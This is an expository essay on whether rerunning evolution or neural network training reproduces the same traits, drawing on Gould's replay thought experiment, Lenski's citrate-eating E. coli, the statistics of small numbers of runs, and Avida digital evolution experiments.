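# Whether rerunning evolution or training from the same start produces the same traits

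## What it means to rerun a process from the same start

Evolution and neural network training both produce complicated things through long series of small changes, some of which happen by chance. When someone restarts either process from the same point, the chance events turn out differently. Some traits reappear anyway, while others appear in only one run.

The best-known statement of the problem is in *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's book about the fossil animals of the Burgess Shale. Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that had happened since, and letting it run again. His main example was the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when a great variety of animal forms arose and only a few lasted. Gould thought survival was closer to a lottery among forms that were equally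 good in different ways, so a replay could leave different survivors. If the survivors had simply been better adapted, every replay would produce the same ones. One survivor was *Pikaia*, an early chordate that Gould took to be a possible ancestor of all vertebrates, including humans. He doubted that a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again. He regretted that nobody could do the experiment, but biologists have since done it many times on a small scale, mostly with microbes.

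### Two senses of contingency

Gould called evolution contingent but never formally defined the word, as Blount, Lenski and Losos note in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018). In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two ideas in it. The first is unpredictability, meaning that evolution can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point in the same environment. The second is causal dependence, meaning that where a lineage ends up depends on where it came from. Whales, for example, have lost their legs for reasons that also keep fish legless, but because they descend from four-legged animals, they still carry small pelvic bones that selection has not removed. Beatty contrasts causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and whose resting place carries no trace of its route.

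Unpredictability and causal dependence can each hold without the other. A thrown die is unpredictable, yet the result does not depend on which face was up in the hand. A train on a branching line is predictable to anyone who knows how the switches are set, yet its destination depends entirely on them. Even specialists conflate the two ideas. Losos and his colleagues opened a paper on Caribbean lizards by saying that unpredictability follows from causal dependence. When Beatty asked about this, Losos confirmed that he had meant something narrower, about replays from *different* starting conditions.

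Beatty also combines the two notions, calling a sequence of events historically contingent if the earlier states are necessary (or strongly necessary) for the outcome but not enough to bring it about. According to *Historicity and Explanation* (2019), he later separates them again, distinguishing being contingent *upon* earlier events from being contingent *per se*. For practical purposes, contingency means that an outcome depends on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Convergence means that separate runs arrive at the same trait.

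Unpredictability and causal dependence need different experiments. A researcher can test the first by running the process many times from one start, but testing the second requires several different starts in a common environment. *Anolis* lizards come close to the second experiment. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico have no species of *Anolis* in common, yet each island has a short-legged species that lives on twigs and a long-legged one that lives low on tree trunks. According to American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), the twig lizards of different islands are almost never close relatives; a twig lizard's nearest kin are usually other kinds of lizard on its own island. So the same few types evolved repeatedly from different ancestors, a convergence that would not be expected on Gould's view.

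### Where the chance comes from

Natural selection is the systematic part of evolution. Individuals whose inherited traits suit the environment leave more descendants on average, so those traits spread. But selection can only act on variants that already exist. New ones come from mutation, which changes DNA at random, and from recombination, which shuffles existing variants into new combinations. Chance also affects which individuals survive, and this effect is called drift. In a bacterial experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, a researcher moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask every day and eventually destroys the rest. If only one cell carries a very beneficial new mutation at the time of transfer, it has a one in a hundred chance of being moved.

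Mutation and drift can have lasting effects because selection often cannot bring a population back to the same place. The effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present, which biologists call epistasis, so the order in which mutations arrive can open some routes and close others. This is usually pictured as a landscape in which each position is a genotype and the height is its fitness. On a smooth landscape with one peak, every population reaches the top given enough time, but if there are several peaks, the first few steps can decide which one a population climbs. The picture is helpful, but Blount and colleagues warn that biologists mostly infer the landscape's shape from the same outcomes they use it to explain.

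Gradient training, the standard way of making a neural network, has no population and no deaths. A network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, which together turn an input into an output. The training program starts from random weights, feeds in a small batch of examples and computes a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

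w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for a very large number of batches. Given the weights and the batch, the step itself involves no luck. Chance enters through the initial weights and the order of the examples, and, where the network learns by trial and error, through the actions it happens to try. The landscape picture carries over, upside down, with valleys of low loss in place of summits.

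A computer generates pseudo-random numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed produces the same "accidents" in the same order. This illustrates an old objection to Gould's thought experiment. In *Replaying the Tape of Life*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers points out that for a determinist, an identical start guarantees an identical replay, which makes the thought experiment trivial. He considers ways around this objection, including quantum indeterminacy (though he is unsure how much it could matter to events like asteroid strikes) and a change to the start too small for any observer to notice. The problem is easier to avoid in a simulation, where the experimenter can leave the population exactly as it was and change the seed.

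### Four kinds of rerun

A rerun is any repetition of an evolutionary or training process from the same starting point. Researchers can use different kinds of rerun to answer different questions.

Running a deterministic simulator with the same seed gives an exact copy. This is handy for bookkeeping. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, suggest running many simulated populations without detailed records, then repeating the interesting ones from their seeds with full record-keeping switched on. As evidence of repeatability an exact copy is worth nothing: five copies of one run are still one run. (On graphics processors, a fixed seed does not always yield even that.)

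*Parallel reruns* start at the same time from one identical state, and each then has its own chance events. Lenski's experiment, which grew twelve populations from a single clone, is of this type, and so is any set of neural networks that differ only in their seeds. For neural networks, "the same start" is slightly ambiguous because the seed often sets the initial weights as well as the order of the data. Two networks with different seeds may therefore share a design and data but start with different weights. To find out which of these two sources of chance matters, an experimenter has to vary them one at a time.

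A *replay* starts from a saved intermediate state of an earlier run. Microbiologists freeze samples of their populations every few hundred generations and can thaw them years later, while programmers save snapshots. Unlike parallel reruns, replays from a series of saved states show when an outcome became likely. Zachary Blount used them to find out how one of Lenski's twelve populations came to eat citrate. Ferguson and Lalejini advise saving the whole population where possible, because replays from a sample can give biased results, especially where members compete with or depend on one another.

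Finally, the experimenter can change the start slightly on purpose. Suppose a parent and its offspring differ by two mutations, and replays from the offspring succeed far more often. Ordinary replays cannot show which mutation was responsible, because no individual in the history had only one of them. Ferguson and Lalejini solve this by building individuals with each mutation alone and replaying from those too, which they call an engineered replay.

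Gould is inconsistent about whether the replay begins from an identical start or an altered one. In one place he writes of an "identical starting point", in another of altering an early event "ever so slightly". Blount and colleagues think that his remarks as a whole lean towards the altered start. Beatty disagrees. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, he cites a passage in which Gould's key experiment begins before the die-off, with the Burgess animals all still alive. He also objects that if the experimenter removes *Pikaia* by hand, the replay can show that *Pikaia* mattered but not whether its survival was luck, which is the interesting part. Beatty seems right about that. Altering the start is a good way to find causes, but it's poorly suited to finding out how often something would have happened anyway.

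### How finely to compare

Suppose a researcher evolves small computer programs to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, tests them on every n from 1 to 100, and runs the procedure twenty times, each with a different seed. Every run ends in a program that passes all the tests, but no two of these programs match line for line. Thirteen of them use a loop that adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The other seven multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result.

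Whether the same trait came back depends on the level of description, that is, on how finely the researcher compares the outcomes. All twenty runs behaved the same on the tests, thirteen used the same method, and no two produced exactly the same code. Even the agreement in behaviour holds only over a certain range of inputs, because given n = −3, which no test included, a loop of this kind returns 0 and the formula returns 3.

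Real populations show both effects. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species and found that separate runs tend to be most similar in overall fitness, less similar in the underlying traits, and least similar in their genes. Even when the same genes change, the exact mutations usually differ. They also found that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved commonly perform differently in other environments, much as the adding programs do at −3.

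At the finest level, the differences can be large even under strong selection. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* describes selecting proteins for a new function and comparing their sequences, with variance measured as the probability that two randomly chosen variable sites differ. This variance was on average 30% higher between runs from the same start than within a single run, and a further 80% higher between runs from different starts. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a division between levels in evolving viruses.

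No single level of description is the right one for deciding whether two traits are the same. Birds, bats and insects all fly, and a biologist can count their wings as one solution found three times or as three solutions. Researchers can fix the level before counting. Otherwise, almost any set of runs will support whichever answer they prefer.

### Measuring what came back

The simplest measure is the fraction of replays that produce the trait. If k of n replays from a saved state produce it, that state's potentiation for the trait is k/n. If potentiation jumps between one saved state and the next, something happened in between that made the trait more likely. Ferguson and Lalejini call this a potentiating event and distinguish it from the actualising event, the final step that produces the trait. Potentiation can also fall, and it depends on how long the replays run. Ferguson and Lalejini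 recommend running every replay to the same total number of generations as the original, so in a history of 1,000 generations, a replay from generation 300 runs for another 700. Laboratory biologists, short of time, have instead run all their replays for the same additional period. The two conventions can give different figures for the same saved state because, under the first, a late replay has less time to produce the trait.

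For traits that vary by degree, such as growth rate or drug resistance, biologists use a design developed by Travisano and colleagues to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. It requires several different ancestors and several runs from each.

- *Adaptation* is the shift in the mean: the average over all runs at the end, minus the average of the ancestors at the start.
- *Chance* is the square root of the variance among runs from one ancestor.
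- *History* is the square root of the variance among ancestors, which means the variance among the average results for each ancestor, less the part that chance alone would produce.

Taking square roots puts all three in the same units as the trait. As an invented example, suppose three ancestors score 2, 4 and 6, and each founds three runs. The runs end at 9, 10 and 11 for the lowest ancestor, 10, 11 and 12 for the middle one, and 11, 12 and 13 for the highest. The mean has risen from 4 to 11, so adaptation is 7. Runs from the same ancestor have a variance of 1, so chance is 1. The averages for the three ancestors' runs are 10, 11 and 12, which also have a variance of 1. Chance accounts for a third of that variance because each average covers three runs. This leaves 2/3, so history is √(2/3), or about 0.8. The ancestors' scores had a standard deviation of 2, so selection has erased more than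 half, but not all, of their initial difference.

Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, applied this split to *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes infections resistant to many drugs. They started with six ancestors that had already adapted to one antibiotic, three in biofilms and three in free-floating culture. They then grew three populations from each ancestor in increasing doses of a different antibiotic, ceftazidime. After three days at a low dose, history accounted for 61.7% of the variation in resistance, selection (their word for adaptation) for 30.7% and chance for 7.6%. By day twelve, at eight times that dose, selection had risen to 47.8% and history had fallen to 31.4%. Strong selection had overridden much of the effect of history, but the percentages must add up to 100, so history's share can fall simply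 because the mean has moved a long way, even while the descendants of different ancestors remain as far apart as before.

### How many runs are enough

Every figure of this kind is an estimate from a sample, and the samples are often tiny. Take the most favourable case, in which a researcher does n runs and the trait appears in all of them. If the true failure rate is π and the runs are independent, a clean record has probability (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for π gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

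π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They caution against calling a treatment harmless on that evidence. The same arithmetic applies when every run succeeds.

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
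|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Five runs without a failure are thus compatible with a process that fails almost half the time. It takes 59 such runs to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 5%. Above about thirty runs, 3/n is a good enough approximation of this bound. Ferguson and Lalejini describe a hypothetical case in which fifty populations all solve a problem, and they call the starting state already fully potentiated. By the formula, fifty successes out of fifty are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. They acknowledge that a measured 0% or 100% may not be a true 0% or 100%.

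The formula also works in reverse. If a trait appears in none of twelve runs, its true rate could still be as high as 22%. If it appears in one of the twelve, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to about 38%, which shows little more than that the trait is possible and not the rule. Small samples also limit comparisons between saved states. Suppose twenty replays from an early state give no successes and twenty from a later state give four. If the two states were equally good, four successes scattered at random over the forty replays would all land in the later group about 5% of the time, so the difference may not reflect a potentiating event.

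This reasoning assumes that the runs are independent. Networks that share their initial weights, for example, provide less evidence about the effect of new initial weights than the same number of independently initialized networks would. The bound also applies only to the procedure that produced the runs, because changing the environment, the data or the reward creates a new process whose failure rate may differ.

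### Whether a trait recurs and whether a designer can make it recur

The counts so far describe what a process does when nobody steers it. A designer wants to know whether she can reliably make the process produce a target value, meaning a disposition she has chosen, such as altruism, cooperation or refusal of harmful requests.

Someone running the process may still be able to get a trait that rarely recurs. If the trait appears without intervention in only one run in twenty, 59 runs give her a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and she can keep that run and discard the others. She can also change what the process rewards, or find a saved state from which the trait usually follows and start all later runs there. A high rate of recurrence doesn't always help her, since a trait that returns in every run may be one she wants to get rid of.

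It is uncertain how much replay experiments can help a designer. After finding the events that made success likely in one run, she might try to make such events more common in future runs. Ferguson and Lalejini ask whether this could raise the success rate, and they call the question "currently unanswered". Replays analyze past runs, and they need at least one success to analyze. They are also too slow to guide a run in progress, since measuring the potentiation of a state takes longer than letting the run finish.

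Keeping only the good runs is difficult because someone has to recognise them. All twenty adding programs had perfect scores, so a designer choosing by score could not have told which ones would return 0 at −3.

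## Bacteria that evolved to eat citrate

Richard Lenski's twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* are the longest-running parallel reruns of their kind. Each population grows in its own flask of broth, with a little glucose for food. Every day, the laboratory transfers about 3 million cells from each flask to fresh broth, where they multiply a hundredfold overnight. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. Every 75 days, or roughly 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population.

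Nothing gets in from outside, the bacteria do not exchange genes, and the conditions never change. Any difference between the twelve populations must therefore come from which mutations arose, in what order, and which survived the transfers.

### What came back and what did not

By 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells than their ancestor, as Blount and colleagues report in their 2018 review. Fitness rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and by generation 60,000 the populations' fitness levels were similar but not equal. The populations had accumulated beneficial mutations in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. Many had also lost the ability to grow on substances absent from the broth.

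Other traits appeared in only some flasks. Half the populations have defects in DNA repair, so they collect mutations much faster than the rest. Several have split into two or more lineages that live side by side. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012) reports three populations that had come to need citrate, another ingredient of the broth, to grow well on glucose. These bacteria use citrate to obtain iron rather than as food, but one other population does eat it.

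Lenski's broth contains about twelve molecules of citrate, the acid that makes orange juice sharp, for every molecule of glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traced the high citrate level to a recipe that the microbiologist Bernard Davis developed around 1950 for an unrelated technique involving penicillin. Later laboratories used the recipe without reducing the citrate. *E. coli* can digest citrate, but when oxygen is present it does not make the transporter protein that would carry citrate into the cell. Microbiologists treat this inability as one of the species' defining traits. Before 2003, the literature contained one report of a spontaneous mutant that could take in citrate when oxygen was present.

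On 25 January 2003 Tim Cooper, a researcher in the laboratory, noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven. Every earlier cloudy flask had turned out to contain foreign bacteria, so the laboratory discarded the population and in March restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Cooper's colleagues found that cells from it grew on plates where citrate was the only food. The cells also carried two mutations found only in that population, so they could not have come from outside.

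The restart was an accidental replay, but it began too late to provide evidence about the trait's origin. Weak citrate users had already appeared by about generation 31,500. Their stronger descendants took over shortly after generation 33,000 and clouded the flask.

### Replays from the freezer

Lenski and Zachary Blount, then a new graduate student, saw two possible reasons why the trait had taken so long to evolve and appeared only once. It might require a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might require several mutations, and selection could not favour the early ones for giving access to citrate because they gave none. Replays should succeed equally often from any point in the population's history if the first explanation is right, and more often from points after the early mutations if the second is.

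Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this with three replay experiments in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008). Blount took clones that could not eat citrate from 16 points in the population's history, starting with the original ancestor. He used them to start thousands of new populations, including at least 200 for most of the generations sampled, and looked for citrate users. The experiments took almost three years and used more than 40 trillion cells. The trait evolved again 17 times, according to Blount's account in American Scientist, and each time the starting clone came from generation 20,000 or later. In all three experiments, clones from later generations evolved the trait more often, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*.

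Luck is a poor explanation for why all 17 successes came from replays started at generation 20,000 or later. If, for example, a quarter of the replays had started earlier and the trait were equally likely from every start, the probability of this result would be 0.75^17, or less than 1%. Blount also found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. By the 3/n rule, which estimates an upper limit for the rate of an event not seen in n trials, the ancestor probably produces fewer than one citrate user per 2.8 trillion cells.

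The population's history had clearly raised its chance of evolving citrate use from almost zero, but the chance was still tiny. Seventeen successes in thousands of replays is less than 1%. A dozen replays from a generation 20,000 sample would most likely have produced no bacteria that could eat citrate.

### How the trait arose

To potentiation and actualization Blount and his colleagues add a third phase, *refinement*, in which further mutations improve the trait.

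Potentiation began early on, when a mutant evolved that took up glucose faster but leaked acetate, the acid in vinegar, into the broth. Just before generation 20,000, another mutant began switching to acetate before the glucose had run out. Two successive later mutations adjusted the chemical cycle that cells use to process acetate. The same cycle processes citrate, so adapting to acetate happened to prepare this lineage for citrate too. Erik Quandt, who led much of the genetic work, found that removing the last of these mutations from an early citrate user made access to citrate harmful. Some of the other eleven populations had one or both of the first two kinds of acetate mutation, but none had the third as well.

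Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* that at least three lineages had lived together in the flask for more than 10,000 generations before the ability to eat citrate appeared. It arose in one of them, but all three contained clones that could evolve it in replays, which suggests that more than one earlier mutation had made it more likely to evolve.

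Competition from other mutants also helped delay the evolution of citrate use. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that eating citrate would have been slightly beneficial even to the ancestor. But at that stage, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were spreading through the population, and a rare cell with only a slight advantage would have been outcompeted. Adaptation to glucose then made the trait harmful for a time. When later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to evolve better use of citrate.

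The actualizing mutation, at around generation 31,000, was a copying error that left two identical stretches of DNA side by side. The bacteria already had a gene for a citrate transporter, *citT*, and the duplication placed a copy of it next to a promoter (a stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active) that works when oxygen is present.

Refinement of the trait was far more predictable. Extra copies of the new arrangement strengthened it, as did a mutation that turned on a second transporter, *dctA*. The first transporter expels a useful molecule, such as succinate, for every citrate it brings in, and the second brings the expelled molecule back. Selection could now favor each improvement directly, and Blount no longer regards this stage as contingent. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes new populations that the experimenters founded from citrate users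 and grew for 2,500 generations, some on citrate alone and others in the original broth. Many of the same mutations arose in separate populations, although some populations unexpectedly appeared to lose fitness.

Bacteria that could not eat citrate survived alongside the new citrate-eating type for more than 10,000 generations and then died out, as Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*.

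Something similar to potentiation has happened in nature. The glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that helps regulate metabolism and stress in bony vertebrates, responds specifically to cortisol, but its ancestor responded to several hormones. Joseph Thornton's group reconstructed the ancestral protein and gave it the five mutations that had narrowed its response, and the resulting protein responded to no hormone. The five mutations narrowed the response only when combined with others that had no effect on hormone sensitivity by themselves. Selection cannot have favoured those other mutations for making the later change possible.

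A trait that depends on earlier mutations can still arise in nearly every run if those mutations do. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* describes both repeated evolution and dependence on earlier mutations in *E. coli* under long starvation. Citrate use was rare because the particular combination of earlier mutations it depended on was rare.

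### Citrate users in a few weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's method. They distinguished direct selection, in which only the desired mutant can grow, from a screen, in which its parent can grow too. Lenski's experiment is a screen because every cell can live on the glucose in the flasks. The one mutant known before 2003 came from something closer to direct selection. Barry Hall found it in 1982, after 14 days, while trying to make *E. coli* eat a different compound.

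The team ran several versions of the experiment. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. Others also had enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, and the team transferred these cultures weekly instead of daily. The cells used up the glucose or glycerol overnight and then had little but citrate to live on for days. The results below are from nine weeks of these weekly transfers at the citrate concentration in Lenski's broth, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

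| Strain | Flasks that produced citrate users | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| K-12, a common laboratory strain | 15 of 16 | 70% to 99.8% |
| B, the strain from which Lenski's ancestor comes | 4 of 12 | 10% to 65% |
| Lenski's own ancestor | 6 of 12 | 21% to 79% |

Nine weekly transfers amount to about 60 generations. Across all versions, the team obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within 12 generations. The four genomes they sequenced had extra copies of the transporter gene and new promoters to switch it on, the same class of changes as in Lenski's citrate users. When the team deleted the gene, the bacteria never evolved the ability to eat citrate.

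Lenski's side has not disputed that such mutants exist. The 2018 review mentions them but says obtaining them took prolonged, intense and focused selection. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) says Lenski and others consider the direct-selection results irrelevant to how the trait arose in the long-term experiment.

Minnich and Hovde disagree and offer two other explanations for the delay. The first is that extra copies of the transporter gene arise often but are easily lost. When the bacteria are moved to a new flask every day, selection favours the extra copies for part of the day and works against them for the rest, whereas a week in the same flask gives them time to spread. The second is that strain B has a five-letter deletion in the gene *dcuS*, so it can't switch on the second transporter in the normal way. K-12 has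 a working copy of *dcuS*, and they suggest that if Lenski had chosen K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have filled with citrate users quickly.

They estimate that the probability of gaining the first transporter is about 10⁻⁵ and that of repairing the second is about 10⁻⁹, so about one cell in 10¹⁴ should have both. They put the number of cells in 33,000 generations at about 10¹⁴ and conclude that these odds explain the wait without any special history. But if 3 million cells are 1% of a population, a full flask holds 300 million, and 33,000 generations at 6.6 a day take 5,000 days. That makes 1.5 trillion cells in each population and 18 trillion in all twelve, less than a fifth of 10¹⁴. They also assume that the odds stayed the same, but Blount's replays are evidence that they changed.

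The two sets of experiments are compatible. Within each of Blount's experiments, every clone faced the same conditions and only its place in the population's history varied, so the replays show that history mattered under those conditions. Van Hofwegen and colleagues kept the ancestor but changed the conditions, and showed that a different regime can make that history unnecessary. Ashley Taylor, reporting on the dispute in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called it more a matter of semantics than of science, which seems about right. Even the argument from strain B implies a kind of contingency, because if a five-letter deletion in the ancestor's past determined whether citrate users would take over the twelve flasks, the outcome depended on the lineage's history.

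How often a trait recurs therefore depends on both the starting point and the selection regime. Under daily transfers, one population in twelve has evolved to eat citrate, and Minnich and Hovde note that no other has done so in the twenty years since. Under weekly transfers, half the flasks of the same strain evolved the trait in about two months. Changing the schedule would have been a far better way to get citrate users than waiting or searching the freezer for a promising sample. Half is still not a reliable rate, and the citrate users from Lenski's strain grew only weakly because the team did not continue that part of the experiment long enough to refine the trait. The rate of 15 flasks out of 16 came from changing the strain as well as the schedule.

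### Why fitness converges more than cell size

Moving populations to a new environment can also erase differences that earlier evolution produced. Travisano and colleagues, whose method separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history, took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone and grew all 36 for 1,000 generations on the sugar maltose. The clones had all adapted to glucose, but through different mutations, and their fitness on maltose varied widely at the start. By the end, the populations had nearly the same fitness on maltose whichever clone they came from.

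Cell size, which is only weakly correlated with fitness, still showed more of the effects of history and chance. Selection always acts on fitness, and the populations that start with the lowest fitness have the most to gain. It acts on cell size only to the extent that size affects growth and survival. If two populations grow equally well with cells of different sizes, selection doesn't make the sizes converge, and the difference can last indefinitely.

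A difference in fitness can also be a poor guide to which lineage will eventually prevail. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Woods and colleagues on another of Lenski's populations, in which one lineage eventually displaced another that had been fitter early on. Replays showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations, because of an interaction between mutations in two places in the genome.

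### Starting points further apart

The clones in the maltose experiment had been separate for only 2,000 generations. Of the 51 laboratory studies in the 2018 review, 14 started from populations with different histories. Several found that fitness converged in the new environment while the genes still differed. In others, convergence was incomplete. Two closely related genotypes of a virus had clearly different capacities for further adaptation, and *E. coli* strains from different host animals adapted to the same glucose broth at different rates, a difference their initial fitness did not explain. By contrast, 230 yeast strains bred from two very different parents tended strongly to converge. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and that different outcomes become more likely as lineages spend longer apart and in more distinct environments.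 They describe the support from replay experiments as tentative.

Comparisons in nature support the same conclusion. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both live on grubs that they dig out of dead wood. The woodpecker uses its beak, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger, because primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. *Phelsuma* geckos spread over islands in the Indian Ocean with conditions similar to those in the Caribbean, but evolved into a different set of types from the Caribbean's *Anolis* lizards. Blount cautions in his thesis that subtle differences between the islands may explain some of the difference in types.

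Experiments on proteins can keep the environment the same while varying how closely related the starting points are. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie and colleagues (2021) reconstructed proteins from different points in the history of one family and selected them all for the same changes in function. Runs from distantly related proteins had almost no mutations in common, even under the same strong selection. At any point in the family's history, many different sets of mutations could produce the required function, so even runs from the same protein differed by chance. The mutations that had accumulated between one ancestor and the next also changed which sets would work.

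## Computer programs evolved and replayed from saved generations

Populations of computer programs are much easier to replay than Blount's bacteria. The experimenter can save every member of every generation, restart any generation hundreds of times, and look up each mutation afterwards.

### How Avida works

Much of this research uses Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program, or digital organism, is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, which a virtual processor runs in order. Copying errors occasionally give an offspring a changed, missing or extra instruction. The offspring takes a grid cell next to its parent, replacing any program already there.

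Programs compete for processor time, and they can gain more of it by computing logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros that the environment supplies. Only one of the 26 instructions, *nand*, does any logic by itself. It compares two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. A program has to build the other functions out of *nand* operations, and a function that needs at least n of them multiplies the program's speed by 2ⁿ. NOT, which swaps ones and zeros, needs one and doubles the speed. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions is EQU ("equals"), which returns 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. It needs five *nand* operations and multiplies the speed by 32.

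The experimenter sets these rewards but doesn't decide which mutations are beneficial. A mutation is beneficial if it makes the program reproduce faster, either because copying takes fewer steps or because the program receives more processor time.

### EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started 50 populations from the same hand-written program of 50 instructions, which could copy itself but compute nothing. Each population had 3,600 members and its own random seed. After about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed, 23 had evolved EQU (46%, with an exact 95% interval of 32% to 61%).

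The 23 populations had arrived at the same function by very different routes. Counting only births in which the offspring differed from its parent, the line of descent to the first EQU program took as few as 51 steps in one population and as many as 721 in another. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough. The first EQU programs were between 49 and 356 instructions long. To find out how many of these instructions EQU depended on, the researchers blanked them out one at a time and checked whether the program could still compute the function. The answer ranged from 17 to 43. (The 17 is too low, because that program had some redundant parts, which this test misses.)

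All 23 populations evolved simpler functions before EQU. In each population, the parent of the first program to compute EQU could compute at least four of the other eight functions, and typically seven. No particular one of the eight was necessary, since each was missing from at least one parent.

Lenski and colleagues also ran ten populations in each of 36 environments that gave no reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), and at least once in every environment. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations went through more genotypes on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million when every function earned a reward). Chance does not plausibly explain so large a difference in how often EQU evolved.

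Rewarding only EQU was therefore a very poor way to get it. The reward for EQU was as large as before, but without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which the populations could have built it.

Some of the steps towards EQU were harmful when they happened. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Step 110 destroyed the program's ability to compute the simple function NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype, and the next mutation in the line produced EQU. To test whether the timing was a coincidence, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program. EQU disappeared, so it depended on that mutation. In five of the 23 populations, a harmful mutation came immediately before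 EQU, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. The test did not cover harmful mutations from earlier in the lineages, which may also have mattered.

### History in a new environment

Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, moved digital populations between environments and found that they adapted quickly, although their evolutionary history still had a significant effect on their fitness. History mattered more when the old and new environments were similar than when they were very different. In a similar environment, much of what a population already does is still useful, so it has less to gain and differences between populations can persist. In a very different environment, every population has to acquire most of its abilities again.

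Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, asked whether a population's history can become too long for selection to overcome. With Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski, he evolved ten populations from one ancestor, then restarted each from an early, a middle and a late point in two new environments. In the environment that resembled the old one, history affected fitness as much as adaptation did in the populations with the longest history. In the environment that favoured different traits, adaptation affected fitness far more than history did, even in those populations. Genome length, which was under weak selection, depended mostly on history and chance in both environments, much as cell size did in Lenski's bacteria.

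Yedid, Ofria and Lenski (2008) studied a complex trait that digital communities had evolved and then lost in a mass extinction. They started replays from survivors to see whether the trait would evolve again. Both chance and the survivors' history affected whether it did.

The ancestor in most Avida experiments is a program that a person wrote. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) looked for ancestors that could arise by accident by testing every possible genome of eight instructions, about 209 billion in total. They found 914 that could copy themselves, while no genome of seven instructions could. The 914 replicators belong to two classes with different copying methods, named *fg* and *hc* after pairs of instructions that are common in each. Single-instruction substitutions cannot turn a replicator of one class into one of the other without passing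 through an eight-instruction genome that cannot copy itself.

They then evolved ten populations from each of the 914 replicators. Almost all the replicators became fitter, but the *fg* class improved more, grew longer genomes and evolved more logic functions. The *hc* class evolved few or no logic functions (none according to the paper's results section, though its discussion limits this to "most populations"). The kind of replicator that came first therefore had a large effect on what could evolve later.

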